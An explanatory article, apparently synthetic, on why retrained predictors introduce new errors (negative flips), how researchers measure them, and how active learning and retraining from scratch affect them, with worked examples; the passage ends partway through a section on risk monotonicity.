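# New Errors from Retraining a Predictor: How They Arise and How They Are Caught

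## What an update can do to each input

A predictor is a learned model that maps an input to an answer. The input may be a photograph and the answer the name of the thing in it, or the input may be a question and the answer a paragraph of text. Organisations that run predictors replace them from time to time with a new version, often because they have gathered more training data, and the new version usually has the higher average accuracy. It can nonetheless fail on inputs that the old version handled correctly. Engineers call such a loss of correct behaviour a regression, a word they took from software testing, where it means that something worked before an update and stopped working after it. (Regression analysis, the statistical method, is unrelated.)

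Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of several openly downloadable language models. Moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, in small versions of these Alibaba models, raised average accuracy by about four percentage points across multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. But Qwen3 got some questions wrong that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Qwen2.5 correctly gave the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 gave the howler monkey. In a word problem, a teacher holds five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 gave the correct total, $7,425. Qwen3 gave $2,925, which is the total if the weekday classes are counted for only one day.

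### The retraining loop

A predictor usually outputs a confidence score with its answer. When the possible answers form a fixed list, the score is commonly the probability that the predictor assigns to its top answer. In a task with two classes, it therefore runs from 0.5, where the predictor rates both classes equally likely, to 1. For generated text, which has no such list, Sheng and Lu use the average log-probability of the tokens, the word fragments that make up the output. An answer can be wrong even when its confidence is 0.99.

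Training requires inputs with known correct answers, called labels, and labels can be expensive. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives some figures: annotating one minute of speech word by word takes about ten minutes, and marking its individual sounds takes nearly seven hours. Marking genes and diseases in biomedical text often calls for a biologist with a PhD. Unlabelled inputs, meanwhile, are often plentiful. Active learning is the attempt to spend a labelling budget only where it helps most. In the version that matters here, a team holds a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled inputs, and repeats four steps:

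1. Choose a batch of inputs from the pool. A popular rule, uncertainty sampling, takes the inputs on which the current predictor has the lowest confidence.
2. Pay people to label the batch.
3. Add the batch to the labelled set and retrain.
4. Put the new version in the place of the old one.

*PromptAL* (2025), a method for adapting language models with few labels, retrains the same original model in each round on all the labelled data collected so far. With a budget of B labels and batches of size Q, this takes B/Q rounds. A team can instead continue from the latest weights, but this risks forgetting, in which the model loses earlier correct behaviour as it trains on new data. Some teams also add a rejector, a component that withholds doubtful answers.

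Researchers usually judge the loop by a learning curve, which, as Settles explains, plots accuracy or a similar score against the number of labels acquired. Accuracy might rise from 90% to 92% between two neighbouring points, but the curve doesn't show which inputs' predictions changed.

### Four outcomes

Finding that out means running both versions on the same test inputs and comparing the answers one at a time. Both versions may be right on an input, or both wrong. A positive flip is an input that the old version answers wrongly and the new version answers correctly. A negative flip is an input that the old version answers correctly and the new version answers wrongly. Here is an invented example, a task with two possible answers and 10,000 test inputs:

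| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 8,700 | 300 (negative flips) |
| **Old version wrong** | 500 (positive flips) | 500 |

The old version is right on 8,700 + 300 = 9,000 inputs, or 90%. The new version is right on 8,700 + 500 = 9,200, or 92%. The 8,700 inputs appear in both sums and cancel, which leaves

change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / test inputs = (500 − 300) / 10,000 = 2 percentage points.

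So accuracy rises by two points even though 300 errors are new. The identity holds for any two versions, and because it depends only on the difference between positive and negative flips, the accuracies barely constrain the number of negative flips. A rise from 90% to 92% could come from 200 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 1,000 positive and 800 negative flips. In the second case, the new version has corrected every old mistake, and all 800 of its own are new.

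Real updates do more harm than the minimum in that range. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) replaced a smaller version of Google's text model BERT with a larger one on the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy rose by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of the test inputs were negative flips, about eight times the gain. By the identity, positive flips must have been about 3.17%, so the update changed far more results than one would guess from the accuracy gain alone.

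### The same flips, several rates

Researchers have turned counts like these into a number of different rates. For the running example they come out as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate (NFR) | 300 / 10,000 | 3% |
| Negative flips among inputs the old version got right | 300 / 9,000 | 3.3% |
| Negative flip impact | 300 / 800 | 37.5% |
| Relative NFR | 3% / (90% × 8%) | 41.7% |
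| Disagreement rate | 800 / 10,000 | 8% |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image classifiers, introduced the negative flip rate, which divides by all test inputs. Xie and colleagues use the same rate. Sheng and Lu keep the name but divide by the inputs that the old version answered correctly. Subtracting their rate from 100% gives the share of the old version's correct answers that remain correct after the update (here 96.7%). Two earlier papers use this share. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls it the compatibility score, and *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) calls it backward trust compatibility.

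In the example, the choice of denominator makes little difference (3% against 3.3%) because the old version is right nine times in ten. It matters much more when the old version is weak. Sheng and Lu's material includes HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The old versions solved between 43 and 125 of them, and each update introduced 10 to 17 negative flips. For an old version that solved 43 tasks, even ten flips give a rate of 23% by Sheng and Lu's definition, which divides by the tasks the old version solved, but 6% if divided by all 164 tasks.

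Negative flip impact is the share of the new version's errors that the old version did not make. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, and measured values of up to 29%. Their results also show that the choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In one update they replaced a program that works out the grammar of sentences with another of a different design, and scored it both by whole sentences and by single words. The NFR was higher for sentences (3.84% against 2.14%), but the negative flip impact was higher for words (25.57% against 11.24%). The new program makes some mistake in about a third of all sentences but misjudges only about 8% of words, so negative flip impact divides the word flips by a much smaller error rate.

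Relative NFR, also from Yan and colleagues, divides the number of negative flips by the number expected if the two versions made their errors independently. With independent errors, the new version would fail on 8% of the 9,000 inputs that the old version got right, which is 720. The actual 300 flips are 41.7% of that. This correction, too, can reverse a ranking. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) lists both rates for a range of training methods. On one image benchmark, one variant of a method has a lower NFR than another (11.94% against 12.12%) but a higher relative NFR (45.63% against 44.19%).

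These definitions are all valid, but they differ, so a "flip rate" of 5% in one paper and 15% in another may describe updates of equal quality. To compare the papers, a reader needs the accuracies of both the old and new versions. Dividing NFR by the old version's accuracy gives the rate among inputs the old version answered correctly, and dividing NFR by the new version's error rate gives the negative flip impact.

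### Changed answers, with or without labels

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the two versions give different answers. Unlike the rates above, it doesn't require labels for the test inputs. Much of the literature calls it churn, following Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, whose paper *Launch and Iterate* dealt with the wins and losses that cancel out between successive versions of a product.

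In a task with two classes, every changed answer is either a positive or a negative flip, so the disagreement rate is the sum of the two: 5% + 3% = 8% in the example. Together with the accuracy identity, this gives a useful shortcut:

NFR = (disagreement rate − gain in accuracy) / 2 = (8% − 2%) / 2 = 3%.

Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of identical design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would produce an NFR of 5.2% with no gain in accuracy.

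Accuracy alone does not determine the disagreement rate, just as it does not determine the negative flip rate. In the example, the disagreement rate must be at least 2%, the difference in accuracy, and at most 18%, the sum of the two error rates (10% + 8%). *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves the upper bound. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 1% to 19% for a similar update, from 90% to 91% accuracy.

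With more than two possible answers, the shortcut gives only an upper bound on the NFR, because some disagreements are changes from one wrong answer to another. Researchers differ on whether these changes matter. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) treats them as benign. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) object in *MUSCLE*, a paper on updating language models, that users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake and that the workaround fails when the mistake changes. They propose a variant of the NFR that counts every input on which the new answer is wrong and different from the old one. For summaries and other free text, where "right" and "wrong" are too coarse, they score each version's output by its similarity to a reference text and count the inputs on which the score fell. Whether a change between wrong answers matters probably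 depends on whether anyone has adapted to the old mistake.

### Why a new error can cost more than an old one

A positive flip cancels a negative flip in the overall accuracy, but often not for the people who rely on the predictor, because they have arranged their work around the old version's failures. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults a predictor of hospital readmissions that is 95% accurate. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she has no reason to start checking its predictions for them. Experiments with paid participants support this concern.

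Programmers also adapt software to a predictor's outputs. Srivastava and colleagues describe a finance department that uses a text-recognition program to read receipts and keeps a list of fake company names, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros for the letter o. A retrained program that is better on average may read the zeros as letters and output "Google llc." That name isn't on the list, so the fraudulent receipt goes through. This example and the previous one are hypothetical, but neither requires unusual circumstances. Yan and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, say companies seldom update their trained models, despite frequent published improvements, because an update might break downstream software.

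New errors do not do extra harm to everyone. Someone who first uses the predictor after the update has no habits to unlearn, so correcting 500 errors and introducing 300 gives that person a better product. The update is harder to justify to a returning bank customer whom the old version would have approved for a loan and the new one turns down, an example from Watson-Daniels and colleagues. How heavily to weigh the 300 new errors therefore depends on who was relying on the old answers. Before anyone can weigh them, they need to know when retraining produces such errors and how to find them.

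## Choosing which inputs to label

New errors can start before retraining, with the choice of inputs to label. Uncertainty sampling uses the current predictor's probabilities to choose inputs with low-confidence predictions. This works well where the predictor's mistakes have low confidence, but it misses the mistakes made with high confidence.

### Three measures of uncertainty

*Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Raj and Bach, 2021) lists three common ways to rank inputs. Least confidence picks the input whose top class has the lowest probability. Margin sampling picks the input with the smallest gap between its two most probable classes. Entropy sampling picks the input with the highest entropy, which is the negative sum of each class probability times its logarithm. Entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely.

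Suppose a predictor sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and the team can afford one more label.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox | 1 − top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.16 |

For photograph A, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Entropy sampling therefore picks A, least confidence picks B and margin sampling picks C. Raj and Bach note that researchers have reached no consensus on which measure to use. With two classes, all three measures pick the same input, because each depends only on the top probability. They pick the input closest to the decision boundary, where the predictor gives each class a probability of 0.5.

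### Why it often saves labels

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* uses points on a line to show the appeal of choosing which inputs to label. Every point to the left of some unknown threshold is negative, and every point to the right is positive. If locating the threshold precisely enough takes a million random labels, a binary search needs only about 20, because each label goes to the middle of the stretch where the threshold could still be and rules out half of it.

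Real data are less tidy, and the savings are smaller. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, worked out how much smaller for logistic regression. (Despite its name, this is a classifier. It adds up an input's features with learned weights and converts the total into a probability p.) The information that one label carries about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at the decision boundary but only about 0.01 where p is 0.99, so random sampling spends many labels on inputs that teach the predictor almost nothing. If the probabilities are accurate on average, the mean of p(1 − p) over random inputs lies between half the error rate and the full error rate. Dividing 0.25 by these two bounds gives

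1 / (4 × error rate) < label saving < 1 / (2 × error rate),

where the label saving is the number of labels that random sampling needs for a given accuracy, divided by the number that uncertainty sampling needs. The error rate is the one the classifier would reach with unlimited data. At 5% error, uncertainty sampling needs five to ten times fewer labels. At 25% error, the factor is between one and two. On 21 real datasets, Mussmann and Liang found a saving of at least threefold wherever the error was below 10%. They had set aside a few unusual datasets, including one on which accuracy fell as random labels accumulated, a problem that belongs to retraining.

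Other comparisons had more mixed results. Yang and Loog (2016), in *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression*, started with one label per class and compared entropy sampling with random sampling. Entropy sampling did significantly better on 33 of 44 datasets and significantly worse on four. On 80 pairs of image classes from the photograph collection ImageNet, it won on 58 and lost on 15. Eight selection methods more elaborate than entropy sampling all scored below random sampling on average on those images. *probly* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty, reports a similar pattern for data in tables, where no newer method beat plain margin sampling and most did not beat random sampling.

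*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier benchmarks and finds that they contradict each other. In one benchmark, random sampling beat most strategies in 89% of the experiments. Gonsior and colleagues attribute the contradictions to differences in set-up, such as the datasets, batch sizes and type of predictor. They ran over 4.5 million combinations of such settings to study their influence.

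The benefit of choosing which inputs to label also depends on the labeling budget. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) found modest early gains on image benchmarks, but the methods converged as labels accumulated. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) proves, for a simplified learner, that it is best to over-sample the part of the data that is quicker to learn when labels are few, and the other part when labels are many. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that active learning can lose its advantage when there are very few initial labels, when the batches are large or when the data shift. It recommends repeating random baselines, because published results for random sampling differ by up to 13% even with the same dataset and settings.

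All of these comparisons measure average accuracy. Mussmann and Liang's formula also assumes that both kinds of sampling eventually produce the same classifier, which isn't always true.

### A group that never gets a query

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example in which uncertainty sampling settles on a worse classifier even with unlimited labels. The inputs lie on a line in four groups. The predictor can only choose a threshold, answering negative to its left and positive to its right. No threshold is perfect. The best one, w\*, lies between the first and second groups, but uncertainty sampling ends up at w, in the middle of the third group.

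| Group, from left to right | Share of inputs | True label | Errors with w | Errors with w\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | negative | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 5% | positive | 5% | 0 |
| Third, left half | 2.5% | negative | 0 | 2.5% |
| Third, right half | 2.5% | positive | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 45% | positive | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

A small random sample will probably come entirely from the two large groups at the ends. The first threshold then falls about halfway between them, inside the third group. The unlabelled inputs nearest the threshold are also in the third group, so every later query comes from there. These labels move the threshold to w, which divides the third group perfectly. The second group lies well to the left, where the predictor gives confident negative answers, so the team never finds out that the group's labels are positive.

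In this loop, the predictor has made the errors on the second group since the first round. They become negative flips if the team uses the resulting predictor to replace one that had the threshold w\*, perhaps because its training data came from random sampling. The NFR would be 5%, with only 2.5% positive flips. The team could not detect the problem from the loop's labels, because none of them come from the second group. If a rejector withholds only low-confidence answers, the labels that people supply for those inputs can have the same gap.

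Whether a group goes missing depends heavily on the size of the initial random sample. A sample of ten misses a group that makes up 5% of the inputs about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while a sample of a hundred misses it 0.6% of the time. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse for inputs with many features, because there are more regions where a group can go unsampled. Yang and Loog reproduced the problem with artificial two-dimensional data that had two large clusters in the middle and smaller ones further out. Most of the nine active methods, including entropy sampling, took their queries mainly from the middle clusters, and random sampling beat eight of the nine.

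### Different starting labels, different mistakes

*Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) describes mathematically the more general behaviour that the four-group example illustrates. The zero-one loss is the share of inputs that a predictor gets wrong. Minimising it directly is computationally intractable, so training minimises a smoother substitute, which also penalises correct answers with low confidence. For a linear classifier, the usual substitutes are convex, so they have a single valley, and training on labels for randomly chosen inputs leads to the bottom of that valley from any starting point.

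Uncertainty sampling changes what training minimises in effect. When the decision boundary shifts slightly, only the inputs right next to it get a different answer. Those are the inputs that uncertainty sampling adds. Close to the boundary the slope of the substitute is nearly constant, so each new label pushes the boundary about equally hard, towards one side if it is positive and towards the other if it is negative. The net push is in the direction that reduces the number of wrong answers. In symbols,

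E[∇ℓ(z, θ)] = η ∇Z(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, ℓ(z, θ) for the substitute loss on a newly queried input z, Z for a slightly smoothed zero-one loss and η for a positive number. The left side is the average pull of a new label on the weights, and the right side is the slope of the error rate. Retraining multiplies this pull by a matrix (hence "preconditioned" in the title), but with enough regularisation, a penalty on large weights, the step still leads downhill on average.

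This explains why uncertainty sampling sometimes ends with a lower error rate than training on every available label, since it targets the error rate more directly. It also explains why uncertainty sampling sometimes fails. The zero-one loss can have several valleys, and a predictor that descends into a shallow one stays there. Mussmann and Liang built an artificial dataset of four clusters whose zero-one loss has four valleys. In each valley the predictor gets a different cluster wrong, with error rates of about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Runs of uncertainty sampling that started from two labeled inputs ended in all four valleys, depending on which two inputs were labeled first. Random sampling led to an error rate of about 20%.

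Mussmann and Liang's example shows how many flips there can be, although they did not count them. Suppose the old version is in the 20% valley, and the team repeats the whole process with new starting labels that lead to the 10% valley. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The new version gets the old problem cluster right but fails on a cluster containing 10% of the inputs, which the old version got right. The NFR is about 10%, and nearly all of the new version's errors are new.

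Mussmann and Liang tested uncertainty sampling on 22 real datasets, starting with between 2 and 7,000 randomly chosen labeled inputs and running it ten times at each size. As the starting set grew, the final error fell on average and varied less between runs. Uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling on most datasets and for most starting sizes. Their complete argument assumes a convex training loss, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

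### Hard inputs attract wrong labels

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. But an input may be close to the decision boundary because it is ambiguous, and people may mislabel it too. The results in *probly* suggest that uncertainty sampling can't easily avoid such inputs. The paper distinguishes uncertainty caused by ambiguity in the input from uncertainty that more data would remove. On tabular data, methods that selected inputs using both kinds of uncertainty consistently did better than methods that used only the second.

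Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested whether wrong labels cancel the benefit of uncertainty sampling. It might collect more wrong labels than random sampling does, or the same number might do more damage near the boundary. Uy used three public datasets with two classes each: breast tumours (569 cases), banknotes (1,372) and signals from the MAGIC gamma-ray telescope (19,020). Uy split each dataset at random 100 times and ran both margin sampling and random sampling on every split. Each run began with 20 correct labels and added five labels at a time up to 120, retraining a logistic regression from scratch at every step.

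Uy then corrupted the labels at eight average rates from 2.5% to 30%. In one condition, every label had the same chance of being wrong. In the other, the chance rose with an input's difficulty, which Uy measured by its closeness to the decision boundary of a separate, more flexible classifier. If 10% of labels are wrong on average and the mean difficulty is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, Uy's formula gives the easiest inputs a 2% chance of a wrong label and the hardest a 41.5% chance.

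With clean labels, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) on all three datasets. Averaged over the learning curve, the gain was 1.09 percentage points on MAGIC, 1.45 on banknotes and 1.77 on breast tumours. In a longer run on the tumour data, the gain peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and had shrunk to 0.27 by 400 labels.

On breast tumours, difficulty-dependent label noise cut the advantage by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than uniform noise did at six of the eight noise rates. Uy found no reliable difference on the other two datasets. The average advantage over the learning curve never turned negative, even with 30% wrong labels. To separate the effect of the number of wrong labels from that of their position, Uy also ran uncertainty sampling with uniform noise adjusted to produce about as many wrong labels as the difficulty-dependent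 noise. The position caused no detectable extra harm after correction for multiple tests, and on MAGIC the difficulty-dependent noise was significantly less harmful at two of the rates. The harm therefore seems to depend more on the number of wrong labels than on their position, though the noise was artificial and real annotators may err in other patterns.

The most worrying result for a team about to release an update came from MAGIC with clean labels, where the task is to tell gamma rays from background events. According to the dataset's documentation, accepting a background event is worse than missing a gamma ray, so a user would set a strict threshold that lets through, say, only 1% of the background. With 120 labels, uncertainty sampling gave a balanced accuracy 1.12 points higher than random sampling. But at the 1% threshold, the share of gamma rays detected was 3.20 points lower, a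 loss of about 79 of the roughly 2,470 gamma rays in each test set. The loss grew to 5.19 points at a threshold that let through 2% of the background and to 9.23 points at 10%.

A likely reason is that uncertainty sampling selects inputs with predicted probabilities near 0.5, while results at a strict threshold depend on how well the predictor ranks inputs with much higher probabilities. Uy did not test this explanation.

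### Counting flips from round to round

Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, measured new errors during active learning. They trained an image classifier from scratch in each round and compared it with the one from the round before. In the first experiment, they used entropy, margin and least-confidence sampling on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). Accuracy rose from round to round in every case. The NFR fell on CIFAR-10 but rose on CIFAR-100.

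To find out why, Benkert and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes. As labels accumulated, the NFR fell with 5 or 20 classes but rose with 50 or 100. They suggest that with more classes, there are fewer labeled examples of each, so a new batch can shift the decision boundaries further. Class imbalance had a similar effect. The NFR fell with 15 equally common classes, but rose when the classes that dominated the test set were rare in the training data.

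Part of the contrast may be arithmetic. A predictor that is right on 10% of the test images can't have an NFR above 10% at the next update, because it can only lose the answers it had right. Classifiers with many classes and few labels start with low accuracy, so the limit on their NFR is low at first and rises as they improve. Dividing by the number of images the old version got right would remove this effect, but Benkert and colleagues divide by all test images.

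The NFR itself is high. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with ten classes, entropy sampling raised accuracy from 61.5% with about 15,500 labels to 63.5% with about 20,600 labels over five rounds, an average gain of 0.4 points per round. In the last of these rounds, the NFR was 10.1%, about 25 times the average gain, and the new version got wrong roughly one in six of the inputs that the previous version had classified correctly.

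These figures do not show that uncertainty sampling caused the flips, because Benkert and colleagues did not compare it with random sampling on the image collections, and retraining from scratch produces flips even without new labels. Their results do refute the assumption that negative flips decline as accuracy rises.

### Labelling the inputs that flip

Benkert and colleagues also asked which labels would reduce the flips. In an idealised experiment, they used the pool's hidden labels to sort its images by the four possible outcomes of the latest update, then drew the next batch at random from only one group.

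| Next labels come from | Accuracy | NFR | Trend of NFR over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | lowest | lowest | rising |
| Both versions wrong | high in later rounds | higher | falling |
| Positive flips | low in early rounds | low | rising |
| Negative flips | among the highest | lower than for "both versions wrong" | falling |

Images that both versions get right add little information, so the predictor stays stable and improves slowly. Negative flips offered the best combination. A real team can't pick them out, since it doesn't yet have the labels, so Benkert and colleagues devised a method called RoSE to estimate them:

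1. Run the latest two versions on the unlabelled pool and keep the images on which their answers differ.
2. Give each of these images a score for how likely the new answer is to be wrong, based on the new version's raw outputs.
3. Keep the images with the highest scores. The number to keep is the size of the pool times the error rate on a small labelled validation set.
4. Apply the usual rule, such as entropy sampling, to the images that remain.

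The first step also lets through images whose answer changed from one mistake to another. At 63.5% accuracy, the third step lets through up to 36.5% of the pool, so it removes nothing if fewer answers than that have changed. In that case, RoSE just restricts labelling to inputs whose answer changed.

It still helped in most of the tests. These are the results on CINIC-10 with about 20,600 labels:

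| Rule | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with RoSE | NFR, alone | NFR, with RoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 63.5% | 64.6% | 10.1% | 8.9% |
| Least confidence | 64.0% | 64.3% | 9.9% | 8.9% |
| Margin | 64.6% | 64.3% | 9.4% | 8.8% |

A team that uses entropy sampling could get more than half of the reduction in NFR, and all of the gain in accuracy, just by switching to margin sampling.

RoSE lowered the NFR least consistently with many classes, where it is most needed. Benkert and colleagues combined it with seven selection rules and counted the rounds in which it lowered the NFR. It did so in more than half of the rounds for six of the seven rules on CINIC-10, five on CIFAR-100, and three on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With one rule on TinyImageNet, it lowered the NFR in 21% of the rounds. Accuracy on TinyImageNet improved in most rounds for all seven rules.

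### Other ways to spend the labelling budget

RoSE also needs labels for its validation set. For CIFAR-100, Benkert and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images, which is almost as many as are labelled in five rounds. The method uses these labels only to estimate accuracy, and a few hundred random ones would do that to within a few percentage points. With a smaller validation set, targeting likely flips is worth trying when there are few classes and new errors are especially harmful, though the evidence for it comes from a single paper on image classification.

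Repeated labelling instead reduces the number of wrong labels. Uy recommends it for uncertain inputs, along with passing them to an expert. If three people label an input independently and each has a 10% chance of error, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. For the hardest inputs in the noise example above, where each label has a 41.5% chance of error, the majority is still wrong 37% of the time, at three times the price. Repeated labelling therefore suits inputs on which annotators make occasional mistakes, while an expert or a clearer definition of the classes is a better use of money when annotators are close to guessing. Uncertainty sampling kept its average advantage in Uy's tests even with 30% wrong labels, so it makes sense to measure how often annotators disagree on the queried inputs before paying for any of these remedies.

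Neither of these measures is likely to find a group like the second one in Dasgupta and Hsu's example. Its inputs are never labeled, so there is no label to repeat, and both versions give them the same wrong answer. Labeling some inputs at random does find such a group. If 20 labels in every batch of 100 go to random inputs, the first batch has a 64% chance of including a group that makes up 5% of the data, and three batches have a 95% chance. The random labels make each batch moderately less useful. Where uncertainty sampling needs a fifth as many labels as random sampling, a random label is worth about a fifth of a label near the boundary, so the mixed batch is worth about 84 labels near the boundary instead of 100.

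Several methods add randomness more carefully. Raj and Bach give every input some chance of being queried, but a smaller one when the predictor is more confident about it. They prove that the error rate falls towards zero if a linear boundary separates the classes perfectly. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford weight the queried inputs to correct the bias, so one that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times in training. Dasgupta and Hsu divide the pool into clusters, label random inputs from each, and shift their queries to other clusters once a cluster's labels prove nearly uniform. Dasgupta describes another approach, which considers every classifier that still fits the labels reasonably well and queries the inputs on which these classifiers disagree. In the four-group example, they would disagree about the second group, so the method would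 query inputs from it.

Labeling a fixed share of inputs at random is cruder than any of these methods, but it works with any predictor. If the team keeps some of the random labels out of training, it can also use them to estimate the next version's accuracy and NFR without bias. Labels from near the decision boundary would bias these estimates because they over-represent the inputs whose answers change most easily.

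## Retraining from scratch on the enlarged data

The simplest way to update a predictor with new labels is to train a fresh one on the old and new labels together. The new version usually gets some cases wrong that the old version got right, even though every old label stays in the training data. Many of these errors come from chance in the training process, not from the new labels. Others arise because extra data can raise the expected error, or because new classes compete with old ones.

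### Flips from chance alone

A neural network starts training with random weights and sees its training examples in a random order. Two runs on the same data therefore make different mistakes even when their accuracy is the same, as the pair of image classifiers in the first section did. In another test, Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, twice on ImageNet. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, and replacing the first network with the second gave an NFR of 6.44%. The second network misclassified about one in eleven of the images that the first had classified correctly, with no gain in overall accuracy. Starting both runs from the same pretrained weights didn't prevent these new errors. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, two such runs gave an NFR of 7.77%.

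Language models behaved the same way. Xie and colleagues trained BERT repeatedly on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests, changing only the random seed, which fixes all the random choices. The NFR was between 2.3% and 4.2% on four of the tasks, and 11.4% on a task with only 2,500 training examples.

These measurements are from 2020 and 2021, but newer ones agree. When the training set is small, the particular examples in it also matter. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied nine chemistry datasets with 304 to 4,658 training examples. They drew random samples from each training set, with replacement, and trained a network on each sample. On average, two networks trained this way differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but gave different answers on 8.0% to 21.8%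 of the test inputs. On BACE, a two-class dataset of molecules, the disagreement rate was 16.1%, which implies an NFR of about 8% when accuracy stays the same.

A typical update changes the training data less than this experiment does. Two of the random samples share only about 40% of the original examples, whereas an enlarged dataset contains all the old ones. But the experiment suggests that on small datasets the choice of examples matters more than the seed. Averaging five networks trained on different samples cut the disagreement by 40% to 54%, while averaging five trained on the same sample did not consistently reduce it.

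### Retraining without the new labels

Changed answers, or churn, can increase the labelling needed to confirm an improvement, as Cormier and colleagues explain. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. If only 1% of answers change, every change is a correction, and labelling ten of them is enough to show that the new version is better. If 19% change, only 10 in every 19 changes are corrections, and the team has to label almost 1,000 of them.

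Because chance alone produces churn, the NFR of an update says little about the new labels until the team knows what would have happened without them. That calls for a control:

1. Retrain on the old labels alone with several seeds, and compare each result with the version in use.
2. Retrain on the enlarged data with the same number of seeds, and make the same comparisons.
3. Average the disagreement rate, positive flips and negative flips within each group, and compare the averages.

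*Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) uses the same reasoning and treats the difference between two retrains of one model as the minimum a team should expect between two versions.

Xie and colleagues' results allow this comparison for a change of network. On the task of recognising duplicate questions, replacing the smaller BERT with the larger one gave an NFR of 2.82%, and changing only the smaller one's seed gave 2.32%. With two classes, the disagreement rate is the gain in accuracy plus twice the NFR, so it was 6.0% for the larger network and 4.4% for the new seed. Chance alone therefore changed about three quarters as many answers as the upgrade did.

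The control needs to include positive flips because a more accurate new version makes fewer errors, including new ones. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images per class, the NFR was 3.98% and the positive flip rate was 8.9%. The NFR was lower than the 6.44% for ResNet-18 retrained on unchanged data, although the comparison is rough because the networks differ. Someone who saw only the 3.98% might blame the new images for errors that a retrain without them would have produced anyway.

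### When more data raises the expected error

More training data can make a model worse, even after averaging over many seeds and training sets to remove the effect of chance. In *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) studied how risk, the expected loss on a new input, changes as the training set grows. They call a training method risk monotonic if one more randomly drawn example never raises the risk, on average over all the training sets that could have been drawn. They proved that several standard methods are not risk monotonic, including linear models trained with the squared loss. For any size of training set, there are data on which one more example makes such a model worse on average.

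One of their examples is small enough to work by hand. A model predicts y as h × x, where h is its only weight. Nearly all data points have x = 0.1 and y = 1, which h = 10 fits exactly. One in 100,000 has x = 1 and y = 1, which h = 1 fits exactly. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and y.

With one training example, that example is almost always a common point, and the model learns h = 10. Its loss is then zero on common points and (10 − 1)² = 81 on rare ones, so its risk is 81 / 100,000 = 0.00081. If the training example is a rare point, the model learns h = 1 and has a loss of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 on nearly every test input. With two training examples, one common and one rare, the model learns h = 1.1 / 1.01 ≈ 1.09, which is almost as bad as h = 1.

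| | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rare point in the training set | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Loss on common points in that case | 0.81 | 0.794 |
| Contribution to the risk | 0.000008 | 0.000016 |
| Contribution from rare test points when h = 10 | 0.000810 | 0.000810 |
| Expected risk | 0.000818 | 0.000826 |

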